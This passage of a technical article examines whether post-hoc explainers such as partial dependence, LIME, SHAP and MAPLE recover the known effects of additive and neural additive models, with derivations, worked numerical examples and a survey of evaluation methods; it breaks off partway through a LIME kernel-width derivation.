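# Do post-hoc explainers recover the known effects of additive and neural models?

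## Post-hoc explainers and models whose effects are known

A post-hoc explainer is a method that explains a trained machine-learning model from the outside, usually by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. For a model that predicts house prices from features such as the number of rooms, the age of the building and the distance to the centre, an explainer gives each feature a number or a curve meant to show how much that feature contributed to the predicted price. Partial dependence, LIME, SHAP and MAPLE are four such explainers. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, list medical diagnosis, credit risk analysis and epidemiological modelling among the fields that use explanation methods.

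A feature's contribution to a prediction is harder to check than the prediction itself. A predicted house price can be compared with the eventual sale price, but nobody observes the "true contribution" of the number of rooms to a large neural network's output. Access to the network's parameters may not be enough. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that one can sometimes read the code and every coefficient and still not understand a prediction, because there are too many coefficients. "Black box" in this literature therefore includes models whose code and coefficients are available. One could try to measure a feature's effect by removing it, but the model still needs a value for that input. On natural data, the substitute value can introduce artefacts or produce inputs unlike anything in the training set, as Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026)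 note in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*.

Without an external standard, researchers rely on proxies to evaluate explanations. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics. One common proxy is whether the explanation reproduces the model's output, but an explanation can do this and still misstate each feature's contribution. For example, if the model computes $x_1 + x_2$ and the input is (3, 1), an explanation that credits 1 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$ matches the output of 4, even though the true contributions are 3 and 1.

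In the toy case, we know the explanation is wrong because the model is a sum and we can read off its terms. The same check works for any model whose output is a sum by construction, because each term's contribution to the output is its value, which anyone can compute and compare with the explainer's number.

### Additive models

An additive model has the form

$$F(x) = c + \sum_{j} f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

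where $c$ is a constant and $D_j$ is the small group of features on which the term $f_j$ depends. An *effect* is one of these terms, seen as a function of its features. A *contribution* is the value that an effect takes at one particular input. An effect of one feature alone is a *main effect*; an effect of several features that cannot be split into a sum is an *interaction*.

The words "cannot be split" matter. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, test explainers on random formulas, and as an illustration they offer

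$$F(x) = x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1 x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1}.$$

The model has four features, two of which ($x_2$ and $x_3$) have no effect. Of the two terms that combine features, only the ratio is an interaction. The other, $\log(x_1 x_4)$, equals $\log|x_1| + \log|x_4|$ wherever it is defined, so it splits into two main effects.

Formulas like this one come from a random generator. Additive models also arise by training, and the classical family is the generalised additive model, or GAM:

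$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_K(x_K).$$

Each $f_i$ is a curve in one feature, traditionally a spline, which is a smooth curve made of low-degree polynomial pieces. The traditional fitting procedure, backfitting, takes the features in turn, fits each one's curve to whatever the other curves currently leave unexplained, and repeats until the curves stop changing. The function $g$ is a link function. For predicting a price, it can be the identity. For predicting a probability, it is usually the log-odds, which makes the model additive in log-odds but not in probability. For example, a contribution of 1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.90 only to 0.96. The known effects are on this additive scale, so a fair test has to put the explainer's numbers on it too.

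Neural networks can have the same structure. In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues replace each spline with a small network that takes one feature and returns one number. They train the small networks jointly and add up their outputs, so plots of each network's output against its feature show exactly what the model computes. Carmichael and Scheirer also allow subnetworks that take several features, so that the model can include interactions. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the additive networks of Agarwal and colleagues nearly matched an unrestricted deep network, scoring 0.830 against 0.832 (higher is better). They did clearly worse on Californian house prices, with an error of 0.562 against 0.492, but still beat plain linear regression, which had an error of 0.728.

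### Known up to a convention

The value of a term in an additive model is not unique, because constants can be moved between terms without changing the sum. For example, $F(x) = 3 + 2x_1 + x_2^2$ can also be written as $3 + (2x_1 + 5) + (x_2^2 - 5)$. At $x_1 = 1$, the contribution of $x_1$ is 2 in the first version and 7 in the second. Both versions give the same output for every input, so querying the model cannot distinguish them.

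The usual remedy is centring, which subtracts from each effect its average over the data and adds that average to the constant. Agarwal and colleagues do this for their networks, so a positive contribution means "above the average" and a negative one "below". Centring gives a model without interactions uniquely defined main effects, but it also makes them depend on the data, so the same formula has different centred effects on two data sets with different averages. The choice of average also changes the height of each curve, though not its shape. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 2001) centres its curves to mean zero over the data, whereas *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the average over the distinct values of the feature, which weights rare and common values equally.

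With interactions the freedom is larger, because whole curves can move and not just constants. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) study this in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. One of their examples amounts to the identity

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2 = (x_1 + 1)(x_2 + 1) - 1.$$

The form on the left has two main effects and an interaction. The form on the right is the same function but has only an interaction. The same thing happens with yes/no features. AND and OR look like different kinds of interaction, but removing every main effect leaves the same pattern in both ("exactly one of the two features is on"), with opposite signs.

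Their preferred convention, the functional ANOVA, requires each interaction to average to zero along each of its features while the others stay fixed. Any part of the function that a main effect can represent is therefore assigned to the main effect. These averages also run over a distribution of the data, and the choice of distribution can change the slope of a main effect as well as its height. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean 0, the main effect of $x_1$ in the function above is $x_1$. If their means are 1 instead, the interaction becomes $(x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1)$ and the main effect of $x_1$ becomes $2(x_1 - 1)$, so an explainer that reports a slope of 2 where somebody expected 1 may not have made an error.

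### Four explainers as procedures

**Partial dependence (PDP)**, which Friedman introduced for boosted trees and recommended for any black box, works on one feature at a time. Pick a feature $i$ and a value $z$. Go through the data set, overwrite feature $i$ with $z$ in every row, leave the other features as they are, query the model on each altered row, and average the $n$ outputs:

$$\mathrm{PD}_i(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} F\big(z,\, x^{(k)}_{-i}\big),$$

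where $x^{(k)}_{-i}$ stands for the other features of row $k$. Repeating this for many values of $z$ gives a curve. Anyone who wants to add up the curves of several features has to centre them first, since each one contains the model's average output and the sum would count it once per feature.

**LIME** explains one input at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the general method, which samples points around the input, queries the model on them, weights each point by its closeness to the input, and fits a simple linear model to the weighted outputs, often with a cap on the number of features. Garreau and von Luxburg describe how the standard software handles a table of continuous features. It cuts each feature into four bins holding equal shares of the training data. For each artificial point, it picks a random bin for every feature and draws a value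 inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution. For the linear fit, it replaces each value with a 1 if it falls in the same bin as the input and a 0 if it does not. A point with $k$ zeros gets the weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where the bandwidth $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $k$ grows. The coefficients of the fit are the explanation, and each belongs to a statement such as "feature 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8". Other versions skip the bins and fit the linear model to the feature values themselves, so the coefficients are slopes.

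**SHAP** also explains one input $x$ at a time, and borrows its rule for sharing out the output from the Shapley value of cooperative game theory. It needs a function $v(S)$ that gives the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The contribution it assigns to feature $i$, out of $d$ features, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

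$\phi_i$ is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. The $\phi_i$ and a base value, the expected output with no features present, add up to $F(x)$. The number of feature sets doubles with each additional feature, so *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes Kernel SHAP, which samples sets and estimates the $\phi_i$ with a weighted linear regression.

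SHAP has two versions, which differ in how $v(S)$ handles absent features. Marginal SHAP fills them in from rows of background data, ignoring the features that are present. Conditional SHAP draws them given the present features, so that a tall person gets a plausible weight. The R package SHAPR estimates the conditional distributions this requires. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations but approximate them by assuming that the features are independent, which in practice yields marginal SHAP. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two value functions coincide only under independence, and that every attribution method involves some such choice of reference.

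*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) introduces **MAPLE**, which fits a linear model near one input as LIME does, but uses real data points instead of generated ones. MAPLE first trains a tree ensemble, such as a random forest. It ranks the features by the splits at the roots of the trees and keeps the top-ranked ones, choosing how many by the error on held-out data. It then gives a data point more weight the more often the trees place it in the same leaf as the input. A weighted linear regression on these points, fitted to the black box's predictions, gives one coefficient per retained feature.

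Of the four explainers, only partial dependence directly yields a curve for the whole data set. LIME, SHAP and MAPLE give numbers for a single input, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter a great deal overall but hardly at all near a given input, or the reverse. However, partial dependence can also explain a single input if one reads the curve at the feature's actual value, and Tan and colleagues build a global curve from SHAP by averaging its values over all inputs that share a feature value. SHAP values and centred partial dependence are in units of the model's output, but a MAPLE coefficient is a slope, which has to be multiplied by the feature's value to get an amount in those units.

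### What the model computes and what produced the data

The truth about a feature can mean its role in the model or its role in the process that generated the data. Garreau and von Luxburg retell a case from Caruana and colleagues in which the two differ. A model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, even though doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. This was probably because asthmatic patients were treated fastest and so died less often in the records.

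If an explainer reports that asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk, it describes the model correctly, and a hospital needs that information before using the model. Treating the report as advice about asthma would be dangerous. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes, whether or not the model is right about the world, so this explanation is faithful. An explainer that reported a higher risk would please the doctors but hide the model's flaw. Sarpong and Commey distinguish faithfulness from the question of what would happen if somebody intervened on the feature in the world. Attribution methods answer that question only under assumptions about the data-generating process, and users seldom state those assumptions.

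### Three kinds of check

Carmichael and Scheirer sort tests described as using a "ground truth" into three kinds. One kind, the *annotation check*, compares the explanation with what people marked as important, such as the outline of an object in a photograph. This measures how plausible the explanation looks. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them and an explainer highlights the hull, its output will match the annotations but misrepresent the model.

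A *controlled-data check* builds a data set, usually synthetic, in which a good model should use certain features in a certain way. The tester trains a model on it and compares the explanation with the recipe for the data. Write $E$ for the contribution the explainer reports, $M$ for the model's own and $D$ for the one in the recipe. Then

$$E - D = (E - M) + (M - D),$$

and the test only ever measures the left-hand side. A perfectly faithful explainer gets a bad mark if the model learned something other than the recipe, and an unfaithful one can get a good mark if the two errors cancel. High accuracy makes a large $M - D$ less likely but does not exclude it, since a model can predict well from features that merely accompany the right ones.

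A *white-box check* compares the explanation with the model's own formula. The formula makes $M$ available, so the tester can compute $E - M$, and this is the only check that tests faithfulness directly. White-box checks vary in strictness. Some studies test only whether the explainer finds the features that the model uses, or ranks them correctly. Others compare amounts but take the gradient as the true contribution. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) object that a gradient and a contribution can have opposite signs. For example, the term $x^2$ at $x = -1$ contributes $+1$ but has a slope of $-2$. Additive models allow the strictest check, a comparison of exact contributions.

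Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use another method to base the ground truth on the model's behaviour rather than on how the data were generated. They generate artificial inputs made of parts that can be deleted cleanly, and take the drop in a trained model's output when a part is deleted as that part's true contribution. When parts interact, however, this is a different definition of contribution. If the output is $x_1 x_2$ at the input (2, 3) and deletion means setting a value to 0, deleting either value lowers the output by 6, so the two contributions add up to twice the output.

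A white-box check is fair only if the explainer's output and the model's known effects are converted to the same definition. Carmichael and Scheirer fault two earlier studies for comparing the outputs of LIME and SHAP with the raw coefficients of a linear regression. For the model $2x_1$ at $x_1 = 3$, the coefficient is 2 but the contribution is 6, or less after centring, so a correct SHAP value would have counted as an error.

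Once the definitions match, failures are more informative than successes. Garreau and von Luxburg ask how anyone could trust a method on a deep image classifier if it cannot explain a linear model, and this inference seems sound for a method advertised as working on any model. The reverse inference, from success on a simple model to trust on a complex one, is much weaker. Carmichael and Scheirer grant that their test can expose a poor explainer but cannot prove one faithful for all models. An ordinary neural network usually has more interactions, and interactions among more features, than the additive models that make the test possible.

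## What partial dependence and SHAP return on an additive model

Take a model with main effects only, $F(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. On such a model, partial dependence and marginal SHAP both recover every effect exactly, up to a constant, and the proof takes a few lines of algebra. As a running example, let

$$F(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2^2,$$

with both features uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and explain the output at the input $(0.5, 0.5)$. The true terms there are 1 and 0.75, so the output is 1.75. The derivations also need the average of each term over the data. The first term averages 0. The second averages 1, because the mean of $x_2^2$ on this interval is 1/3.

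### Partial dependence: the effect plus a constant

Partial dependence overwrites feature $i$ with a value $z$ in every row and averages the outputs. Write $\bar f_j$ for the average of $f_j$ over the data. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

$$\mathrm{PD}_i(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[c + f_i(z) + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\big(x_j^{(k)}\big)\Big] = f_i(z) + c + \sum_{j \neq i} \bar f_j .$$

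The terms after $f_i(z)$ do not depend on $z$, so the curve is the effect shifted up or down by a constant.

The derivation does not assume that the features are independent. Each $\bar f_j$ is an average over a single column of the data, so it does not depend on how that column's values are paired with values in the other columns. If $x_2$ were an exact copy of $x_1$, partial dependence would evaluate the model at combinations that never occur in the data, such as $(0.5, -0.9)$, but the formula is still defined there, and the curve for $x_1$ would still be $2z + 1$. Tan and colleagues contrast this with a curve that averages the output only over rows in which feature $i$ has the value $z$. That curve recovers the effects only if the features are independent.

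In the example, the reading for $x_1$ is $1 + 1 = 2$ and the reading for $x_2$ is $0.75 + 0 = 0.75$. They add up to 2.75, which is 1 more than the model's output. To see where the excess comes from, write $\bar F$ for the model's average output and rearrange the formula:

$$\mathrm{PD}_i(z) = f_i(z) - \bar f_i + \bar F .$$

Each partial dependence curve includes the model's full average output $\bar F$, so the sum of the $d$ curves' values at $x$ includes it $d$ times and exceeds $F(x)$ by $(d-1)\bar F$. With ten features and an average output of 1, the excess would be 9. Subtracting each curve's mean before summing, then adding $\bar F$ once, removes the excess.

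Software computes the curve only at a limited number of grid points, which adds a small error. Carmichael and Scheirer use 100 points per feature and interpolate linearly between them. For $3x_2^2$ on an even grid of that size, the interpolation error stays below 0.0004, which is negligible here. Their procedure extrapolates outside the range of the grid, where the derivation gives no guarantee.

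### Marginal SHAP: the effect minus its mean

SHAP starts from $v(S)$, the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from the input and the absent features take theirs from rows of background data. For a model with main effects only,

$$v(S) = c + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j \notin S} \bar f_j ,$$

where $\bar f_j$ is now the average over the background rows. Adding feature $i$ to $S$ replaces $\bar f_i$ with $f_i(x_i)$ and changes nothing else:

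$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = f_i(x_i) - \bar f_i .$$

This difference is the same for every $S$. The Shapley value $\phi_i$ is a weighted average of these differences over all sets $S$ without feature $i$, with weights $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!/d!$ that add up to 1. (There are $\binom{d-1}{s}$ such sets of size $s$, their weights add up to $1/d$, and $s$ takes $d$ values from 0 to $d-1$.) Because the differences are all equal, their weighted average is the same number, so $\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \bar f_i$. As with partial dependence, the result holds even when features are dependent, because the derivation uses only column averages.

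In the example, $v(\emptyset) = 1$, $v(\{1\}) = 2$, $v(\{2\}) = 0.75$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1.75$. Feature 1 adds 1 whether it comes first (from 1 to 2) or second (from 0.75 to 1.75). Feature 2 adds $-0.25$ in either position. The single-feature values, 2 and 0.75, are the two PDP readings. For any model, $\mathrm{PD}_i(x_i)$ is $v(\{i\})$, so a centred PDP reading is the change in output when feature $i$ is added first. On a model without interactions, this change is the same in every position, so centred PDP and marginal SHAP agree.

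| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True terms | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| PDP readings | 2 | 0.75 | none | 2.75 |
| Centred PDP readings | 1 | −0.25 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Marginal SHAP | 1 | −0.25 | 1 | 1.75 |

The SHAP value for $x_2$ is negative, even though $3x_2^2$ never is, because SHAP measures the term against its average. Here the term is 0.75, which is 0.25 below the average of 1. With a single background row, $(0, 0)$, the SHAP values for the same model and input would be 1 and 0.75, with a base value of 0. Both answers are correct relative to their background data. The negative sign also doesn't match the slope, which is $+3$ at this point.

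To compare SHAP values with the terms of a known formula, one has to add back the averages, computed from the background data that the explainer used. Carmichael and Scheirer do this in their tests. Skipping this step can change the score a great deal. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of contributions, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction. It is 0.37 between the true terms $(1, 0.75)$ and the uncorrected SHAP values $(1, -0.25)$, even though the SHAP values are correct. It is 0.04 between the true terms and the uncentred PDP readings $(2, 0.75)$.

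A SHAP dependence plot puts a feature's value on one axis and its SHAP value on the other, with one dot per input. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, shows that if a boosted-tree model treats a feature additively, this plot matches the feature's partial dependence plot up to a vertical shift. This holds even if other features interact with each other.

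Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove the recovery result for marginal SHAP, which they call interventional SHAP, and state that it holds however dependent the features are. Conditional SHAP recovers the effects only under independence. They also fitted a generalised additive model to Californian census records to predict whether a person's commute takes longer than 20 minutes, and ran Kernel SHAP on it with default settings. For the feature they plotted, whose effect is a step function, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

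### Why Kernel SHAP has no subset-sampling error here

Kernel SHAP evaluates $v(S)$ on only a sample of the $2^d$ feature sets and chooses the $\phi_j$ that make

$$v(\emptyset) + \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j$$

fit the sampled values $v(S)$ as closely as possible in weighted least squares, while forcing the $\phi_j$ to add up to $F(x) - v(\emptyset)$. One would expect the answer to depend on which sets the sample happens to contain. On a model with main effects only it does not, because $v(S)$ equals $v(\emptyset) + \sum_{j \in S} (f_j(x_j) - \bar f_j)$ for every set. The regression is fitting a linear function to points that already lie on one. The correct values leave no residual on any sampled set, whatever the weights, so they are the solution as soon as the sample is varied enough to determine the coefficients. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, give the condition: the design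 matrix must have full rank, $d - 1$.

In the running example, one sampled set is enough to determine both SHAP values. If Kernel SHAP samples only $\{1\}$, then $\phi_1 = 2 - 1 = 1$, and the constraint $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 0.75$ gives $\phi_2 = -0.25$.

The background data can still cause error. With 100 random background rows, the average of $3x_2^2$ has a standard error of about 0.09, so the SHAP value for $x_2$, though exact for those rows, will typically differ from the full distribution's value of $-0.25$ by about that much. Software settings can also cause error. Carmichael and Scheirer switched off a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero because it would have removed far too many features.

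If $v$ is not linear, the Kernel SHAP estimate depends on which sets are sampled, and Mayer and Wüthrich prove that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Their example has four features and $v(S) = \exp\big(\sum_{j \in S}\beta_j\big) - 1$, where the $\beta_j$ are $-0.5$, $0.1$, $0.8$ and $-0.2$. The exact Shapley values are about $-0.60$, $0.12$, $0.94$ and $-0.24$, and Kernel SHAP approaches them only gradually. On the scale of $\log(v + 1)$ the same function is linear, so the Shapley values would be the $\beta_j$ themselves and the first full-rank sample would return them exactly. The output scale therefore affects both the correct Shapley values and how much sampling is needed to compute them.

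### What happens to an interaction

Now let $F(x) = x_1 x_2$, where the features are independent and have mean 0. At $(0.8, 0.5)$ the output is 0.4, but the partial dependence of $x_1$ is $0.8$ times the average of $x_2$, which is 0. The partial dependence of $x_2$ is 0 for the same reason. Both curves are flat at 0, so the plots look the same as they would for two features that the model ignores.

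For SHAP, $v(\emptyset) = v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 0$ also holds, but $v(\{1,2\}) = 0.4$. Whichever feature is added second gets the whole 0.4, so each feature averages 0.2 over the two orders. At $(0.8, -0.5)$ both SHAP values would be $-0.2$. The SHAP value of $x_1$ changes sign although $x_1$ is unchanged, so no curve in $x_1$ alone can represent it.

Bordt and von Luxburg give the general rule. First define the pure effects that the value function implies, by subtracting from each group of features whatever its smaller subgroups already explain:

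$$g_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset), \qquad g_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\emptyset),$$

and so on for larger groups. Then

$$\phi_i = g_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} g_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} g_{ijk} + \dots$$

SHAP splits each interaction equally among its features. Under marginal SHAP, $g_i$ is the centred PDP reading, so a feature's SHAP value equals that reading plus the feature's share of every interaction that involves it. If the two values differ when computed from the same background rows, the model must contain an interaction with that feature.

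A feature that the model uses can still have a SHAP value of 0 at some points, because its shares of different interaction terms can cancel. For $F = x_1x_2 - x_1x_3$ at $(0.8, 0.5, 0.5)$, with independent features of mean 0, $x_1$ gets $0.2 - 0.2 = 0$. Bordt and von Luxburg warn about such cases and point out that individual SHAP values do not show whether a model consists of main effects or of complicated interactions. They propose an extension, $n$-Shapley values, which reports interactions of up to $n$ features separately and recovers any additive model whose interactions involve at most $n$ features.

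Bordt and von Luxburg show that the ways of splitting a model into terms correspond one-to-one with the value functions that depend only on the values of the present features. Choosing a version of SHAP therefore means choosing a convention for separating main effects from interactions.

With a small background sample, a PDP can show a main effect that the distribution does not contain. Suppose $x_2$ is uniform with mean 0, but its average over 100 background rows is 0.06, about one standard error. The PDP of $x_1$ in $x_1x_2$ then has a slope of 0.06 instead of 0. Bordt and von Luxburg measured this problem on checkerboard functions, whose only effect is an interaction among $k$ features. With too few samples, their estimates contained spurious lower-order interactions. For $k = 3$ these disappeared as the sample grew. For $k = 7$, even with a million samples, Bordt and von Luxburg could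 detect a large interaction but not measure it precisely.

### Sums over a self-contained group

An interaction is divided among its features by rule, so testing a SHAP value of 0.2 against the formula $x_1x_2$ makes little sense for one feature at a time. The sum over the group can be tested. Call a group of features $A$ self-contained if no term of the model combines a feature in $A$ with one outside it, so that

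$$F(x) = g(x_A) + h(x_{\text{rest}}).$$

Then the marginal SHAP values of the features in $A$ add up to $g(x_A) - \bar g$, the group's effect minus its mean.

To prove this, take any order of adding the features and follow only the part of $v(S)$ that comes from $g$. Before any feature is added, this part is $\bar g$, because $g$ gets all its inputs from the background rows. After the last feature is added, it is $g(x_A)$. Only the features in $A$ change this part, and they change no other part of $v(S)$, so their changes to $v(S)$ add up to $g(x_A) - \bar g$. This is true in every order, so it is also true of the averages over orders, which are the Shapley values.

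The proof does not require independence or any particular form of $g$. For $x_1x_2$ at $(0.8, 0.5)$, the group sum is $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$, which is correct. If the terms overlap, as in $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, the smallest self-contained group is $\{1, 2, 3\}$, and only the sum of its three SHAP values is guaranteed to be correct. In a network where every feature interacts with others, directly or through a chain, the only such group may be the full set. The result then reduces to the fact that the SHAP values and the base value add up to the output. This is true of any model and cannot show how well the explainer divided credit among the features.

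The SHAP library has a separate routine for additive models that assumes there are only main effects. The library's documentation warns that if a model has interactions, the routine gives incorrect values that do not add up to the model's output.

Kernel SHAP can handle pairwise interactions exactly if it uses *paired sampling*, which means that for every sampled set $S$ it also evaluates the complement $S^c$, the features not in $S$. The regression then effectively works with

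$$\frac{1}{2}\big[v(S) + v(\text{all}) - v(S^c)\big].$$

In this average, a pairwise interaction counts fully if both its features are in $S$, half if one is, and not at all if neither is. Giving each feature half of the interaction has the same effect, so the function is linear again, with the Shapley values as coefficients. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that $d - 1$ linearly independent sets and their complements are then enough. For ten features, that is 18 sets instead of 1,024. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains the benefit of pairing similarly, by proving that paired Kernel SHAP is equivalent to a regression that includes the pairwise terms explicitly.

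The guarantee covers the model as a whole, so one complicated interaction can make the estimates inaccurate even for features outside it. Mayer and Wüthrich construct a value function with five features. The first two have at most a pairwise interaction, and the other three form a separate exponential term. The exact value for the first feature is $-0.815$, but paired Kernel SHAP with 100 random samples returned $-0.859$. The regression estimates all coefficients together, so a poor fit for the last three features affects the first two. Permutation SHAP avoids this problem by adding features one by one in sampled orders and averaging the changes. In the same example, it returned the exact values for the first two features from a single order and its reverse. Its group sums are exact even after one order, by the argument in the proof above.

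### PDP curves as the best additive approximation

Partial dependence misses the interaction in $x_1x_2$ completely. Could another set of one-feature curves do better? Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, state a theorem that rules this out for independent features. Among all functions that are a constant plus a sum of one-feature curves, the closest to $F$ in mean squared error is

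$$F_{\text{add}}(x) = \bar F + \sum_{i} \big(\mathrm{PD}_i(x_i) - \bar F\big).$$

They describe the underlying identity as already known and use it as a yardstick for scoring explainers.

The proof relies on the functional ANOVA, which splits $F$ into a constant, main effects, and interactions that average to zero along each of their features. If the features are independent, averaging over the other features is the same as conditioning on $x_i$, so the centred PDP curves are the main effects in this decomposition. Each interaction has mean zero at every fixed value of any single feature. It is therefore uncorrelated with every one-feature curve, and with every sum of such curves. For any additive function $a$, the error then splits into two parts:

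$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F - a)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(F_{\text{add}} - a)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(F - F_{\text{add}})^2\big].$$

The second part does not depend on $a$, and choosing $a = F_{\text{add}}$ makes the first part zero.

Adding a product term to the running example gives $F(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2^2 + x_1x_2$, with independent features. The main effects have a variance of about 2.13 and the interaction 0.11, so the PDP curves reproduce 95% of the model's variance, the most any additive summary can. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ the output is 2, but the centred curves plus the mean output of 1 give only 1.75, because they leave out the interaction's 0.25. The SHAP values are 1.125 and $-0.125$, which add up to the full 2 with the base value of 1. This is possible only because each feature's SHAP value can depend on the other features. Under independence, averaging the SHAP values of $x_1$ over all inputs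 with the same $x_1$ removes the interaction shares and returns the centred PDP curve.

Selbæk and Hammer also conclude that rescaling the curves by fitted coefficients cannot improve the approximation if the features are independent and the data are unlimited.

Without independence, the theorem can fail badly. Let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$, uniform on $[-1, 1]$, and let $F = x_1x_2$. On the data, $F$ equals $x_1^2$, so a single curve in $x_1$ reproduces it, yet both PDP curves are flat. Partial dependence recovers additive models however the features depend on each other, but it is the best additive summary of a non-additive model only when they are independent.

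### The warning against additive explanations

A good additive summary can still mislead about one prediction. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) trained a random forest to predict survival on the Titanic from age, sex and ticket class. It gave a two-year-old boy in second class a prediction of 0.964, which they explained with Break Down, a method that adds features in a chosen order and records how each changes the average prediction. When the order was sex, class, age, second class lowered the boy's predicted survival by 7 percentage points and his age raised it by 81. When age came before class, his age raised it by 27 points and second class raised it by 48.

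Both orders are valid. Across all passengers, second class slightly lowered the model's predictions, but for a small child it raised them a lot. Gosiewska and Biecek prove that SHAP averages over all orders, and here it gives second class $+24$ points. That is a correct Shapley value, but a reader who sees only the average cannot tell that the contribution changes sign with the order. Every order would give the same contributions on a model without interactions, so the spread across orders is a useful check for them. Gosiewska and Biecek sample orders and plot the range of each feature's contributions as an error bar on a Break Down explanation. They note that the bars also indicate the uncertainty of SHAP. They also propose iBreakDown, which can report a pair of interacting features as one entry.

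To see how common the problem is, they ran iBreakDown on 28 classification data sets, with four models for each and 50 predictions per model. They report interactions in about 71% of the 5,600 explanations, but the counts in their tables add up to only 2,036 explanations with at least one interaction, or 36%. The share is 51% for random forests, 46% for boosted trees of depth 3 and 33% for boosted trees of depth 2.

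The figure is 15% for boosted trees of depth 1, which is odd because each tree uses only one feature, so their sum has no interactions. Gosiewska and Biecek blame correlations in the data. But their pseudocode appears to overwrite the chosen features in every row and average the outputs, as partial dependence does. With such averages, $g_{ij}$ is exactly zero for an additive model, however correlated the features are. A likelier cause is the output scale. Boosted classifiers usually add up their trees in log-odds, and the Titanic example explains probabilities. If the benchmark also explained probabilities, the conversion from log-odds would have created interactions. For example, two features that each add 1 to log-odds of 0 raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 and then to 0.88, so whichever is added first gets 23 percentage points and the other gets 15.

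## What LIME and MAPLE return on an additive model

Unlike SHAP and centred partial dependence, MAPLE and unbinned LIME report the slopes of a linear model fitted near the input. In the running example, $F(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2^2$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$, the true terms are 1 and 0.75. In a very small neighbourhood of that input, the best linear model is the tangent plane

$$L(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2 - 0.75.$$

Its three terms are 1, 1.5 and −0.75 at the input, and they add up to the correct output of 1.75. But multiplying slope by value gives $x_2$ a contribution of 1.5, twice the true term, because the correction of −0.75 is in the intercept, which is not assigned to any feature. If several effects are curved, the intercept combines all their corrections into one number, and the fit alone does not show how to divide it among the features. A local linear model can therefore predict the output exactly and still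 give the wrong contribution for every curved effect.

The size of the mistake depends on the shape of the effect. For a term $ax^p$, multiplying the tangent slope by $x$ gives $p$ times the term. For a step that adds 1 to the output whenever $x > 0$, the slope at $x = 0.5$ is 0 although the term contributes 1.

### LIME without bins

Carmichael and Scheirer and also Selbæk and Hammer switched off LIME's binning in their tests. The procedure is then:

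1. Standardise each feature by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Draw artificial points, 5,000 by default, taking each feature independently from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the data.
3. Query the model on each point.
4. Give each point the weight $\exp(-D^2/2\nu^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the input in standardised units and $\nu$ is the kernel width.
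5. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted ridge regression, which minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The default is $\lambda = 1$.

The coefficients are now in units of output per standard deviation. Carmichael and Scheirer divide each by its feature's standard deviation to get a slope per original unit, and adjust the intercept to match. In the example, each feature has a standard deviation of 0.577, so the raw coefficient for $x_1$ would be about 1.15. Comparing that directly with the true slope of 2 would mistake a difference in units for an error in LIME's explanation.

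The normal distribution in step 2 also reaches beyond the data. In the example, about one sampled value in twelve falls outside $[-1, 1]$.

### Kernel width moves the slope from 3 to 0

The samples spread around the data mean, and the weights favour points near the input, so the weighted sample is centred somewhere between the two. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, give the centre as

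$$\tilde\mu = \frac{\nu^2\mu + \sigma^2\xi}{\nu^2 + \sigma^2},$$

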